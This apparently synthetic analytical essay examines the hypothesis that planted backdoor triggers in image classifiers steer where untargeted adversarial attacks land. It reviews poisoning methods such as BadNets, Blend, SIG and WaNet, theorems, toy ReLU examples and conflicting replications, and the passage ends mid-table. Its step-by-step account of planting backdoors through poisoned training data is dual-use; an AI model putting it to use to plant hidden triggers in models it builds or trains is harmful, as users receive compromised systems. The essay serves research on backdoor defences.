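# Backdoor neurons and adversarial examples: does a planted trigger decide where attacks on a neural network go?

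## Backdoors, adversarial examples and the hypothesis that links them

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a backdoored network that reads traffic signs can recognise ordinary stop signs about as well as one without a backdoor, but label a stop sign with a yellow sticker on it as a speed limit sign. An adversarial example is an input altered very slightly, using an optimisation procedure, so that a network misclassifies it. Even networks that nobody has tampered with have adversarial examples. Researchers have mostly treated backdoors and adversarial examples as separate problems, because a backdoor is usually planted during training and an adversarial attack targets the finished network.

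According to a 2022 hypothesis, a backdoor occupies particular neurons, an adversarial attack on the network tends to activate those same neurons, and the altered images then affect the network much as triggered images do. If this is right, whoever plants a trigger also at least partly determines which outputs later attacks on the network will produce.

### How a backdoor gets into a network

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the standard method for planting a backdoor, out of concern about outsourced training. Many users pay a cloud provider to train a network, or download a trained one, and check little beyond its accuracy on held-out images. A malicious trainer would ideally supply two joined networks, one that classifies images and one that detects the trigger and overrides the first. But the customer usually fixes the architecture, so the trainer uses poisoned training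 data to teach a single network both functions.

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck, with 50,000 training images. The attacker picks 5,000 of these at random, stamps the same small patch into a corner of each, and changes their labels to "aeroplane". Training then proceeds as usual on all 50,000. The patch is the only thing the poisoned frogs and trucks share that would justify the new label, so weights that fit the data well will respond to the patch. The result is a backdoored model (some papers write "infected model"); a benign model is a network of the same kind with no planted backdoor. "Aeroplane" is the target label, the one the backdoor makes the model give to triggered images.

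Two percentages measure how well a backdoor attack has worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered images that receive the target label. Clean accuracy is the share of images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) poisoned 10% of the training data. For the patch attack on CIFAR-10, they measured an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 94.67%. A customer who tests such a model on ordinary photographs has no reason to suspect a backdoor. These figures are for the all-to-one setting, where every triggered image goes to one label. In the all-to-all setting, the trigger moves each class to the next one in the list, so there is no single target label.

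Five attacks recur in the experiments on the hypothesis:

- BadNets, the attack of Gu and colleagues, stamps a fixed patch onto the image.
- Blend, from Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, lays a faint second picture k over the whole image x, giving α·k + (1 − α)·x with a small blend ratio α. In a face-recognition system with around 600,000 training images, 115 poisoned ones could be enough for an ASR above 80%.
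- SIG, from Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, adds a weak sinusoidal signal, Δ·sin(2πjf/m) in pixel column j of m, to training images of the target class only. Their labels stay correct, which makes this a "clean-label" attack. Since the network can learn those images without the signal, the attacker has to poison a larger share of them.
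- The input-aware dynamic attack, from Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, trains a second network to generate a different trigger for each image. On CIFAR-10 the ASR was 99.32%, yet the model still classified 88.16% of images correctly when they carried a trigger made for some other image.
- *WaNet* (2021) bends the image with a small, smooth warp and adds no pattern at all.

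A trigger can be a warp, which, unlike a patch, one cannot look for in a picture. So the idea that an adversarial perturbation "works like the trigger" has to mean in general that the two have the same effect inside the network, not that they look alike.

### Adversarial examples

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a loss small, where the loss L measures how far the output is from the correct label. An adversarial attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to make the loss large. For an image x with correct label y and a network with weights θ, the attacker looks for the perturbation r that solves:

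maximise L(x + r, y; θ) over r, subject to ‖r‖ₚ < ε

The pixel values of x + r must also stay within their valid range. The norm ‖r‖ₚ measures the size of the perturbation and must be less than ε, the attacker's budget. Under the maximum norm (p = ∞), every pixel value must change by less than ε. Under the Euclidean norm (p = 2), the attacker can stay within the budget by making large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many.

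Attackers usually solve this only approximately, by changing the image in small steps that raise the loss. In projected gradient descent (PGD), the most common method, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which measures how much the loss would rise for a tiny change in each one. The attacker then moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change now exceeds the budget, the attacker pulls the image back to the nearest point within it, a step called projection. The attacker then repeats the process. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older, related method, takes only one such step.

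An untargeted attack, like the one in the formula, accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack fixes one label in advance and lowers the loss for that label instead. If a targeted attack aimed at "aeroplane" succeeds, the result is not evidence about the backdoor, because the experimenter chose the label. But if an untargeted attack could produce any of nine wrong labels and the results cluster on "aeroplane", something in the network is causing the clustering.

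The usual distinction between adversarial perturbations and backdoor triggers has exceptions. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, describe a perturbation as fitting one image and failing on others, and a trigger as working on any image but only in a model that someone has tampered with. But Gu and colleagues had already mentioned universal perturbations, single patterns that make an ordinary network misclassify many different images. Nguyen and Tran use triggers that each fit only one image, and remark that such triggers are hard to tell from adversarial noise.

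### Neurons, channels and penultimate features

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a non-linear function φ. The output is the neuron's activation. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, the activations of layer i are aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ). A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns every negative sum into zero, so a neuron can have an activation of zero on a given image.

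Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, apply the same small grid of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture. All the neurons that share a filter form a channel, which in effect maps where a certain kind of pattern occurs. Studies of backdoors often treat each channel as a unit and call it a neuron.

The last layer of the network takes a vector h of activations, called the penultimate features, and computes a score w_c·h + b_c for each class c. The class with the highest score becomes the label. When Mu and colleagues compare the "features" of two images, they compare the outputs of the last convolutional layer, directly before this final step.

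### The hypothesis and its wording

In a paper at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023, Mu and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on backdoored image classifiers. The adversarial examples received the backdoor's target label far more often than any other, and their penultimate-layer features lay close to those of triggered images. To explain this, Mu and colleagues proposed that planting a backdoor leaves the network with "backdoor neurons" (a term from earlier work on pruning) that the trigger activates, and that in an adversarial attack these neurons are "more likely to be chosen/locked and activated". They added that the adversarial examples "could work like triggered images". An overlapping group extended the work in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Niu, Sun and colleagues, 2024), which repeated the neuron-level explanation almost word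 for word but left out the remark about working like triggered images.

Both papers introduce this explanation with the words "we speculate". That caution is easy to miss because the 2022 paper's abstract presents it as an observation that adversarial and triggered images "activate the same subset of DNN neurons". The 2024 wording is "tend to activate the same DNN neurons". Both papers infer shared neurons from the similarity of whole feature vectors. Trapdoors were a forerunner of this idea. They are backdoors that a model's owner plants to attract adversarial attacks and make them detectable.

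A geometrical argument makes the speculation plausible. Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as dividing the space of images into regions, one per label. In a model without a backdoor, a photograph of a frog lies some way from the aeroplane region. A backdoor creates a shortcut. Adding the trigger patch moves any image into the aeroplane region, so the smallest change that makes the model label every image "aeroplane" can be no larger than the patch. Adversarial attacks search for small changes with large effects, which include this shortcut.

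The inference is weaker than it looks because it uses "small" in two senses. Wang and colleagues measure a trigger's size roughly by the number of pixels it covers, while PGD usually limits how much pixel values may change. A white square covers few pixels but changes them drastically, so it often far exceeds that limit. The attack would then have to find a fainter pattern that activates the same neurons.

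A ReLU neuron that outputs zero on a clean image passes no gradient back to the pixels, so a backdoor neuron that responded only to the complete trigger would contribute nothing to the gradient that PGD follows at its first step. Even if a network has backdoor neurons, then, whether attacks find the shortcut depends on how strongly those neurons respond to a partial or faint trigger.

### Three claims in one

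The hypothesis bundles together three claims, and evidence for one of them can leave the others untouched.

The localisation claim is that the backdoor depends on a small, identifiable set of neurons. Gu and colleagues found early signs of this. Their backdoored digit classifier had first-layer filters that seemed to detect only the trigger. They saw no such filters in their traffic-sign network, but they found three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer that were active if and only if the trigger was present. They multiplied the incoming weights of these neurons by 100 and retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. Accuracy on triggered signs fell to 30.8%, compared with 61.6% without the amplification. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%, so the neurons were probably not quite as specific to the trigger as they had seemed.

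Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger changed their activation, kept the top 1%, set the others to zero, and found that the attack still worked. The top 1% are therefore sufficient for the backdoor, but not shown to be necessary, since other neurons might carry it as well. The localisation claim would be weakened if the attack success rate stayed high whichever small set of neurons was removed, or fell only when so many were removed that clean accuracy collapsed too. It would also be weakened if competing methods of identifying backdoor neurons selected sets that hardly overlap.

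The selection claim is that adversarial optimisation on a backdoored model activates the backdoor neurons more than it activates other neurons. Testing this requires measuring activations directly. It would count against the claim if adversarial examples left the backdoor neurons about as active as they are on clean images, or raised their activation no more than that of randomly chosen neurons in the same layer.

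The labels that attacks produce are a more indirect check on the selection claim. If untargeted attacks on a backdoored model spread evenly over the wrong labels, the claim would look doubtful. But clustering on the target label does not establish it, because poisoning changes more than a few neurons. In the CIFAR-10 example, relabelling raises the number of training images marked "aeroplane" from 5,000 to about 9,500, while every other class shrinks to about 4,500. A network trained on such data may lean towards "aeroplane" for that reason alone. SIG changes no labels, so it avoids this imbalance and is a more informative case than BadNets.

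The equivalence claim is the strongest. It holds that the perturbations act like the trigger and do so through the same internal route. Backdoor neurons could become active during an attack without causing the label to change, and silencing them tests whether they do cause it. If triggered images then return to their correct labels while adversarial examples stay misclassified, the perturbations were working by some other route, and the equivalence claim is false for that model. A cruder test is to add a perturbation made for one photograph to other photographs. The BadNets patch works on nearly any photograph, so a perturbation that acts like it should push those other photographs to the target label too. This test is uninformative for Nguyen and Tran's image-specific triggers, because a trigger made for one image doesn't work on others.

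### The class-membership explanation

Suppose a network labels two images of frogs "aeroplane", one with a patch in the corner and the other with adversarial noise. For both images, the aeroplane score w_c·h + b_c must be higher than the score of every other class, which restricts the penultimate feature vector h to one region of feature space. Training also tends to gather the features of each class together. The two images will therefore tend to have features similar to each other's and to those of a real aeroplane photograph. On this view, adversarial and triggered images look alike inside the network only because they share a label.

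Niu and colleagues give much the same reason just before they speculate about neurons. They argue that the adversarial attack and the trigger both move an image towards the target class, so the features end up alike. This argument doesn't require backdoor neurons, but it assumes that the attack reaches the target label. Class membership therefore competes with the hypothesis as an explanation for the similar features, but it does little to explain why an untargeted attack should reach that label in the first place.

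The same doubt applies to measurements of single neurons. Wang and colleagues also reconstructed triggers by optimisation, searching for the smallest pattern that would send all clean images to a given label, and compared the results with the original triggers. On traffic signs, the top 1% of neurons had an average activation of 42.86 for clean images, 270.11 with the reconstructed trigger and 304.05 with the original. These similar activations do not establish the equivalence claim, because the neurons were ranked by comparing clean images with triggered ones. That comparison also picks up neurons that serve the target label in general, which any successful push towards that label would activate.

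This objection applies less to the traffic-sign neurons that Gu and colleagues recorded. The trigger in their network led to a randomly chosen wrong label, so there was no single target class for the neurons to represent.

Most feature comparisons lack the control needed to tell the two explanations apart, which is ordinary photographs of the target class passed through the same backdoored model. Adversarial examples should lie closer to triggered images than real aeroplanes do if the hypothesis is right, but no closer if class membership alone explains the resemblance. If the hypothesis is right, the resemblance should probably also begin in earlier layers, where the final label constrains the activations much less. An adversarial frog and the same frog with a patch may resemble each other because both show the same frog, so it is fairer to compare an adversarial frog with a triggered truck.

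## What theory shows: linear classifiers and small networks

Mu and colleagues supported their speculation about backdoor neurons with a theorem about linear classifiers, which are much simpler than neural networks. Niu and colleagues repeated the theorem, and both papers use it to explain why adversarial examples resemble triggered images. In a linear classifier or a very small network, researchers can calculate the best attack exactly and see how much of it points towards the trigger. Such models are therefore useful for checking the logic of the hypothesis, though not for finding out what large networks do.

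### A theorem about linear classifiers

A linear classifier for K classes has K weight vectors w₁, …, w_K, and its score for class j on an image x is the inner product ⟨w_j, x⟩. The trigger is a fixed pattern P, and a triggered image is x + P. The attacker adds P to ℓ training images of the target class l and leaves their labels unchanged, so the theorem models a clean-label attack like SIG, not one like BadNets.

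Write ‖·‖ for Euclidean length and r⊥ for the part of an adversarial perturbation r that lies along P. The theorem puts a lower limit on the share of r that lies along the trigger:

‖r⊥‖ / ‖r‖ ≥ a / √(a² + b²)

with a = (√2 − 1)·ℓ‖P‖² and b = ℓ‖P‖² + √2·K / (exp(τ) + K)

A share of 1 would mean that the perturbation lies entirely along the trigger, and a share of 0 that it is at right angles to it. The full proof is in an earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial Fine-tuning for Backdoor Defense* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022). It makes these assumptions:

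- Every training image has length 1, and together the images occupy a subspace S with fewer dimensions than there are pixel values.
- P is at right angles to S, so clean images have no component along the trigger.
- A benign classifier separates the clean images with margin τ, meaning that the correct class outscores every other class by at least τ. This margin is large compared with the effect of the poisoning: τ ≥ √2·ℓ‖P‖²/λ, where λ is the strength of a training penalty on large weights.
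- The attacker's budget δ is small.

The penalty removes any part of the weights that does not help to fit the data, so each trained weight vector is the sum of a part inside S and a multiple u_j of P. In the proof, Mu and colleagues bound the lowest achievable value of the training objective from above and below. Because of the penalty, any two sets of weights that come close to this value must also be close to each other. They conclude that poisoning leaves most of the classifier unchanged and adds a response to P: the part inside S stays within ℓ‖P‖²/(√2λ) of the benign classifier, the target class's multiple u_l is at least (√2 − 1)ℓ‖P‖²/(√2λ), and every other class's multiple is zero or less.

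The attacker then looks for a single perturbation r, of length at most δ, that maximises the average margin of class l over its strongest rival across all images from other classes. Because δ is small, the strongest rival is always the image's own class. The average margin then equals ⟨αP + v, r⟩ plus a constant, where α is the average amount by which u_l exceeds the corresponding multiple for the image's own class, and v is the average difference between the two classes' weights inside S. The best r points along αP + v. Since P and v are at right angles, its component along the trigger, as a fraction of its length, is α‖P‖ / √(α²‖P‖² + ‖v‖²).

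The last step bounds α from below and ‖v‖ from above. The bound on α follows from the lower limit on u_l. To bound ‖v‖, the proof uses the small contribution that an image classified with a large margin makes to the weights, which means no benign weight vector is longer than K/(λ(exp(τ) + K)). Substituting these bounds cancels λ and gives the formula.

### How much the bound guarantees

The theorem's formula doesn't support the conclusion in both papers that the perturbation is "very similar" to the trigger. Since b is always larger than ℓ‖P‖², the ratio a/b stays below √2 − 1, which is the tangent of 22.5°. The guaranteed share therefore never exceeds sin 22.5°, or about 0.383, however many images the attacker poisons. The table gives values for ten classes and a margin of τ = 5, alongside the average for a random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

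| Case | Share along the trigger | Angle to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.014 | 89° |
| Guarantee for ℓ‖P‖² = 0.1 | 0.214 | 78° |
| Guarantee for ℓ‖P‖² = 1 | 0.355 | 69° |
| Upper limit of the guarantee | 0.383 | 67.5° |

These guarantees are far above chance, but even at their upper limit, they ensure only that the trigger direction accounts for at least 15% of the perturbation's squared length. The actual alignment may be much higher, but the theorem gives no reason to think so.

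The theorem's assumptions lower the guarantee further. Each image has length 1, so the margin τ is at most the length of the difference between two weight vectors, which the proof bounds by 2K/(λ(exp(τ) + K)). The theorem also requires τ ≥ √2·ℓ‖P‖²/λ, so ℓ‖P‖² can be at most √2·K/(exp(τ) + K). For ten classes and τ = 5, this limit is about 0.089, which rules out both values in the table. Under the theorem's assumptions, the guaranteed share is never more than about 0.20.

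The proof also has gaps. The training objective averages the loss over all n images, but the proof omits the factor 1/n when calculating the effect of the poisoned ones. Restoring it changes ℓ to ℓ/n, the poisoned fraction of the training set. Suppose an attacker poisons half of the target class in CIFAR-10, which is 5% of all images, with a trigger whose norm is 0.3 times that of an image. Then (ℓ/n)‖P‖² is 0.0045 and the formula guarantees a share of about 0.02, hardly more than the average for a random direction.

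The proof also treats the loss on a triggered image as falling linearly as the weight on the trigger grows, but the actual loss flattens out once the classifier is confident. Here the triggered images already belong to the target class, and the classifier can recognise them without the trigger, so putting weight on P lowers the loss only a little. The real u_l can therefore be smaller than the minimum in the proof.

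The assumption that P is at right angles to every clean image is also an idealisation. With fifty thousand photographs of 3,072 values each, there is normally no direction at right angles to all of them. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, for example, a white patch in one corner has a positive inner product with any photograph that isn't completely black in that corner.

Even so, if P is at right angles to the clean images, training on triggered images of class l always makes u_l positive and never gives another class a positive multiple. The best small push towards class l in a linear model therefore always has some component along the trigger, though the size of that component is uncertain.

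Other linear analyses show how much the size of the effect can vary. *AEVA* (2021), a backdoor detection method, includes a proof for a linear model trained with squared error and a trigger that overwrites certain pixels. As the number of backdoored examples grows without limit, the share of the adversarial perturbation outside those pixels goes to zero. Alignment is then essentially complete, but the model has stopped using the rest of the picture and can no longer classify ordinary photographs. An attacker who wants to keep clean accuracy high has to stay well short of that limit.

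A stronger trigger does not always leave a stronger trace. In the proof by Mu and colleagues, the lower bound on u_l grows with ‖P‖². But *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026), a high-dimensional theory of backdoor attacks, finds that for a trigger nearly unrelated to the class signal, the term for the trigger direction has the form Aα/(B + Cα²), where α is now the strength of the trigger and A, B and C are positive. This term rises until α reaches √(B/C), then falls.

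### Which label an untargeted attack reaches

The theorem has a more basic limitation as evidence for the hypothesis, because it assumes that the attacker targets class l. It therefore cannot explain why so many of the untargeted attacks run by Mu and colleagues end at class l. Its attacker also uses one perturbation for all images, whereas Mu and colleagues used a separate one for each image. Finally, the theorem concerns only the direction of r, so it does not guarantee that r changes any label.

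In a linear classifier, the distance from an image of class y to the boundary with another class j is the gap between the two scores divided by ‖w_y − w_j‖. Clean images have no component along P, so adding a multiple of P to the weights leaves the gap unchanged but lengthens the weight difference, which shortens the distance. If the trigger part of the difference between w_y and the target class's weights w_l is as long as the rest, the distance to the target class falls by a factor of √2, or about 29%. The boundaries with other classes move much less, because the negative multiples of P are spread over all K − 1 non-target classes. An untargeted attack that crosses the nearest boundary will therefore reach the target class more often, but not when another boundary is still closer.

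Linear theory gives some support to the idea that a planted trigger influences where attacks go. It does not support the localisation claim, because a linear classifier has no hidden neurons. Its backdoor is a direction in pixel space, which can involve every pixel. The selection claim cannot be stated for such a model.

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, prove that a single poisoned training example can be enough to plant a backdoor in a linear model, even if the attacker knows only general facts about the data and the training procedure. When the clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the direction of the poisoned example, the poisoned model gives the same outputs on clean data as one trained without that example, so no test on clean images could reveal the backdoor. An adversarial attack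 would find it easily, because the gradient of a linear score is the weight vector, which is the same at every image and includes the weight on the trigger. Peinemann and colleagues extend their result on planting backdoors to networks with ReLU neurons. The point about gradients applies less easily to these networks, because their gradients change from image to image.

### Dormant neurons and gradient attacks

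An invented classifier with two inputs shows what can go wrong. Let the margin by which the correct class wins be

m = x₁ − 4·max(0, x₂ − b)

with misclassification at m ≤ 0. The input x₁ stands for the ordinary evidence in the picture. The term max(0, x₂ − b) is a ReLU neuron that detects the trigger once x₂ exceeds the threshold b. The clean image is the point (1, 0), and the trigger adds (0, 1) to it. This toy model satisfies the localisation claim by construction, since the whole backdoor sits in one neuron.

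Suppose first that b = −0.1. On the clean image, the neuron's activation is 0.1 and the margin is 0.6. The gradient of the margin is (1, −4), so an attacker who follows it downhill mostly increases x₂. The attack succeeds after a distance of 0.6/√17, or about 0.146, which is also the shortest attack possible. The share of it along the trigger is 4/√17, or 97%, so the hypothesis holds almost exactly in this case.

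Now suppose that b = 0.5. The trigger still works, because the margin at (1, 1) is −1. But on the clean image the neuron's activation is zero and stays zero under any small change, so the neuron contributes nothing to the gradient, which is (1, 0). An attacker who follows the gradient reduces x₁ and reaches the boundary at (0, 0), after a distance of 1. A shorter attack is to move to about (0.82, 0.71), which activates the neuron and reaches the boundary after a distance of 3/√17, or about 0.728, again with 97% of the movement along the trigger.

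A purely local gradient attack therefore cannot find a neuron that is fully inactive on clean inputs. This creates some tension between the localisation and selection claims, because some pruning methods look for backdoor neurons among those that are inactive on clean images.

Random starts partly change this. Many versions of PGD start from a random point within the budget instead of the clean image, and repeat the attack from several such points. In the example with b = 0.5 and a budget of 0.8, about 13% of the points within the budget lie above the neuron's threshold. From those points the gradient includes the neuron, and the attack succeeds through the trigger. From all other points it fails, because a budget of 0.8 is too small for the route along x₁. With ten random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%.

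This remedy depends on the example having only two dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, a random perturbation is nearly at right angles to a given trigger. A perturbation of length 0.8 would typically have a component of about 0.01 along the trigger, far below the threshold of 0.5. A real network, however, has many neurons, and a neuron that detects a trigger usually responds to combinations of features that other changes to the picture can also produce. An attack may therefore activate it at a later step even if it doesn't contribute to the gradient at the start. Experiments on image classifiers suggest that untargeted attacks on a backdoored network cluster on the target label. If they do, then probably either full dormancy is uncommon or PGD activates the neuron at a later step in some similar way.

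### Backdoors as flat regions

*Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, NeurIPS 2022) gives a geometrical account that does involve hidden neurons. It covers triggers that set certain pixels to fixed values. If pictures had only three pixel values, x, y and z, and the trigger set z to 0.6, stamping it onto any picture would move that picture to the plane z = 0.6. If the attack always worked, the network would give every point on that plane the target label.

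Their theorem generalises this picture. If the attack success rate is 100% and no other pattern works as a trigger, the triggered images form exactly one "hyperplane", and the network assigns all of it to the target label. The term is slightly loose, because a coloured 3 by 3 pixel patch fixes 27 values. The triggered images therefore form a flat set with 27 fewer dimensions than the whole space, while a true hyperplane has only one fewer.

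Most of the theorem follows from the way stamping works and would hold for any classifier with such a backdoor. The theorem also assumes that no other pattern works, which can't be true of an ordinary network. A ReLU network's scores change only slightly when the pixels change slightly, so if the target label clearly scores highest for a triggered image, it still scores highest when the patch is slightly different. The region must therefore have some thickness, and an attack can reach its edge without reproducing the trigger exactly.

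Wang, Zhai and colleagues checked the geometry in a small network with two inputs and five layers of 100 ReLU neurons. The data formed five clusters, one per class, and the trigger set the second input to 0.6. As they raised the poisoned share of the training data from 7.5% to 15%, the region the network assigned to the target label came closer to the ideal line at 0.6. The test confirms that training can produce such a region, but they did not examine which neurons were responsible.

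Wang, Zhai and colleagues base their neuron-level explanation on the fact that a ReLU is linear while its input is positive. If a trigger pushes many neurons in a layer into the positive range, the layer acts as a linear function on triggered images, which helps create a flat region. To illustrate this, they trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and compared the inputs to its backdoor neurons with and without the trigger. The inputs moved into the positive range only when the trigger was present. But they had planted this backdoor with a method designed to confine it to certain neurons, so the experiment shows how a localised backdoor behaves but cannot show that ordinary poisoning produces one.

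They then built a defence, called NONE, which resets neurons it identifies as "compromised" during training. A neuron counts as compromised if its input is positive for at least 95% of the training images. This criterion is nearly the opposite of dormancy, and it fits poorly with their own illustration. If 5% of the training images were poisoned, a neuron that responds only to the trigger would have a positive input for about 5% of the training set, so NONE would not reset it.

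NONE nevertheless works well, lowering the average ASR from 93.34% to 1.91% across tests on planted backdoors. Besides resetting neurons, it removes suspicious images from the training data. On BadNets with a ResNet-18, 99.84% of the images it removed were poisoned, and it caught 99.92% of the poisoned images. With nearly all the poisoned images gone, further training might erase the backdoor wherever it sits in the network. So although resetting more than the top 3% of neurons in each layer brought no further improvement, this may not show that the backdoor is localised.

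Results on "natural" backdoors, which are patterns that work as triggers in networks trained on ordinary data, are more informative because there are no poisoned images to remove. In two networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images, such patterns had average success rates of 87.62% and 71.88%. NONE lowered these rates only to 34.21% and 37.49%. If a few compromised neurons caused the whole effect and NONE found them, the rates should have fallen much further.

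A different test modestly supports the idea that a backdoor sits in a few neurons, but only for one kind of attack. NONE uses the most suspicious neurons to decide which images to remove. When the trigger's target label depended on the image's original class, the final ASR was 1.04% if NONE used the top 10% of neurons in each layer and 71.78% if it used all of them. Wang, Zhai and colleagues infer that only a few neurons are compromised and that the others add noise. When the trigger had a single target label, though, the ASR stayed at about 1% whichever share of neurons NONE used. Signs of the poison were then strong enough to survive averaging over the whole layer, so this result is weak evidence about where the backdoor sits.

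The flat-region account also covers only some triggers. WaNet and Blend do not set particular pixels to fixed values, so their triggered images need not form a flat set. Later work treats linearity as a matter of degree. *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compared 14 attacks with 12 defences and found that the defences often fail on certain attacks. According to a summary in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the defences are especially weak against attacks with low linearity or low orthogonality. Orthogonality here means that learning the backdoor and learning the ordinary task change the weights in unrelated directions. It is the counterpart in training to the right angle that Mu and colleagues assume between trigger and images. The linear results are least informative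 about backdoors that lack these properties.

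## What happens when a backdoored image classifier is attacked

Mu and colleagues observed that untargeted attacks on backdoored classifiers tend to produce the backdoor's target label, and that the resulting images have features like those of triggered images. The hypothesis rests on these two observations and the linear theory. The label counts are striking, although a 2026 experiment failed to reproduce them. The inference from similar features to shared neurons is much weaker.

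### Which wrong labels come out

Mu and colleagues attacked 10,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, each one separately. On a benign network, the adversarial examples were spread almost evenly over the classes. On networks backdoored with WaNet, the warping attack, more than 40% received the target label, whichever of the ten classes was the target.

If all nine wrong labels were equally likely, an image from outside the target class would receive the target label 11% of the time. The target label is correct for about a tenth of the sample, so the share of all images wrongly given that label would be 10% by chance and can't exceed about 90%.

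Changing the target label was a good design because it showed that a weakness present before the poisoning cannot explain which label dominated. If attacks pushed all CIFAR-10 networks towards "frog", they would have produced "frog" on every network. Instead, the dominant label changed with the planted one.

Mu and colleagues saw the same pattern with Blend and SIG, and on GTSRB, a 43-class collection of traffic signs. Niu and colleagues added ten classes from ImageNet, a large collection of higher-resolution photographs. They also tested attacks with both the Euclidean and the maximum norm, and with both PGD and the Carlini–Wagner (C&W) attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Both papers show most of these results as heat maps, and the only share given in their main text is "more than 40%".

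The SIG result is especially important because SIG does not enlarge the target class. The all-to-all results are even stronger evidence. Attacks on images of one class mostly produced the label of the next class, as the trigger does. A single class that attracts attacks could not cause this pattern. Visual similarity probably doesn't explain it either, because the order of the classes in CIFAR-10 has little to do with how they look. For example, deer comes after cat, and bird comes after automobile.

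A share of 40% need not mean that the backdoor pulls hard on the attack. Write z_j for the network's score for class j and p_j for the probability it assigns to that class. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient that PGD follows on an image of class y is

∇L = Σ p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y), summed over all j other than y

Each wrong label thus affects the step in proportion to its current probability. Once one label gets slightly ahead, the next step favours it more and puts it further ahead. A small initial advantage for the target label can grow into a large majority over ten or twenty steps, and a small initial disadvantage can nearly eliminate it.

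The outcome should therefore be sensitive to how the adversarial attack is set up. The experiments are hard to assess on this point because Mu and colleagues used different perturbation parameters for each backdoor attack, and their main text gives neither the values nor the rule for choosing them. Their defence retrains the network on adversarial examples that resemble triggered images, so if they picked the settings that made the defence work best, they may also have picked the ones that made the clustering strongest.

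Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found the opposite. They ran untargeted PGD on a backdoored ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with class 0 as the target label. The attack did not favour the target label, which was among the labels it produced least often.

This is close to a direct contradiction, because Niu and colleagues also use CIFAR-10 with class 0 as the target in their main illustration, on a slight variant of the same architecture. The norm is unlikely to explain the difference, since they report the clustering under both norms. The remaining explanations are the size and number of the attack steps, or how the backdoor was trained.

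A well-learned backdoor might leave no bias. A neuron that is inactive on clean images gives the attack no gradient to follow, as in the two-input example with the high threshold. Class imbalance may also matter less than it seems, because after an attacker stamps 5,000 of the training images at random, the 45,000 untouched ones are still balanced. A network that detects the trigger reliably can fit the training images without favouring "aeroplane" when the trigger is absent.

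Two papers report the clustering across several attacks and datasets, so one failed replication does not refute it. The failure is still strong evidence against the claim by Niu and colleagues that the effect is "ubiquitous". The clustering probably depends on conditions that nobody has yet identified.

### Dominant labels in benign networks

The even spread on benign networks, the other half of the comparison, is less certain than it looks. Research on universal perturbations, where one pattern has to fool a network on many images, has found very different behavior in benign networks.

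*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) applied such patterns to ImageNet photographs and drew a graph with an arrow from class i to class j if the pattern changed the label of most class i images to j. The arrows led to a few dominant labels. The algorithm did not target these labels, and the paper suggests that they occupy large regions of the space of images. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) studies only targeted patterns, but also notes that untargeted ones generally push most images to a single label.

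*FG-UAP* (2022) reports a result that makes these patterns look even more like triggers. When the network was given only the perturbation, it chose the same class that it chose most often for the perturbed photographs. The pattern behaves like a faint picture of one class that overrides whatever else is in the image, though nobody planted it. Wang, Zhai and colleagues found similar natural backdoors in networks trained on clean CIFAR-10 images.

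So a universal attack that keeps producing one label is not by itself a sign of a backdoor. This objection doesn't apply to the experiments of Mu and colleagues, because they fit a separate perturbation to each image and the dominant label followed the planted one.

But the same findings are a problem for the geometrical argument that attacks will tend to take the shortcut a backdoor creates. Benign networks seem to have such shortcuts already, and if the even spread reported by Mu and colleagues is right, image-by-image attacks on benign networks mostly don't take them. In that case, the argument needs more than the existence of a shortcut. A planted backdoor would have to be much easier to reach from an ordinary photograph than a natural one, or poisoning would have to change the network in some further way. The comparison is rough, since the work on dominant labels used ImageNet networks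 and Mu and colleagues used CIFAR-10. A proper test would measure natural shortcuts and image-by-image attacks on the same benign network.

An even total can also hide patterns within individual classes. If attacks turned every cat into a dog and every dog into a cat, and paired off the other eight classes in the same way, the histogram would be flat, with a tenth of the adversarial examples at each label, even though each image had only one possible wrong label. A fairer baseline is the distribution of wrong labels for each original class, averaged over several benign networks trained from different random starting points.

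### Distances between features

Mu and colleagues then compared penultimate-layer features by Euclidean distance, again on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. They measured how far the triggered image is from an adversarial example made on the benign model and from one made on the backdoored model. Niu and colleagues repeated the comparison, but measured from the backdoored model's adversarial example to see whether it is closer to the benign model's adversarial example or to the triggered image.

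| Backdoor | Mu and colleagues: triggered image to benign model's example | Triggered image to backdoored model's example | Niu and colleagues: backdoored model's example to benign model's example | Backdoored model's example to triggered image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 135.91 | 78.18 | 1.86 | 0.93 |
| Blend | 124.22 | 75.09 | 1.60 | 0.82 |
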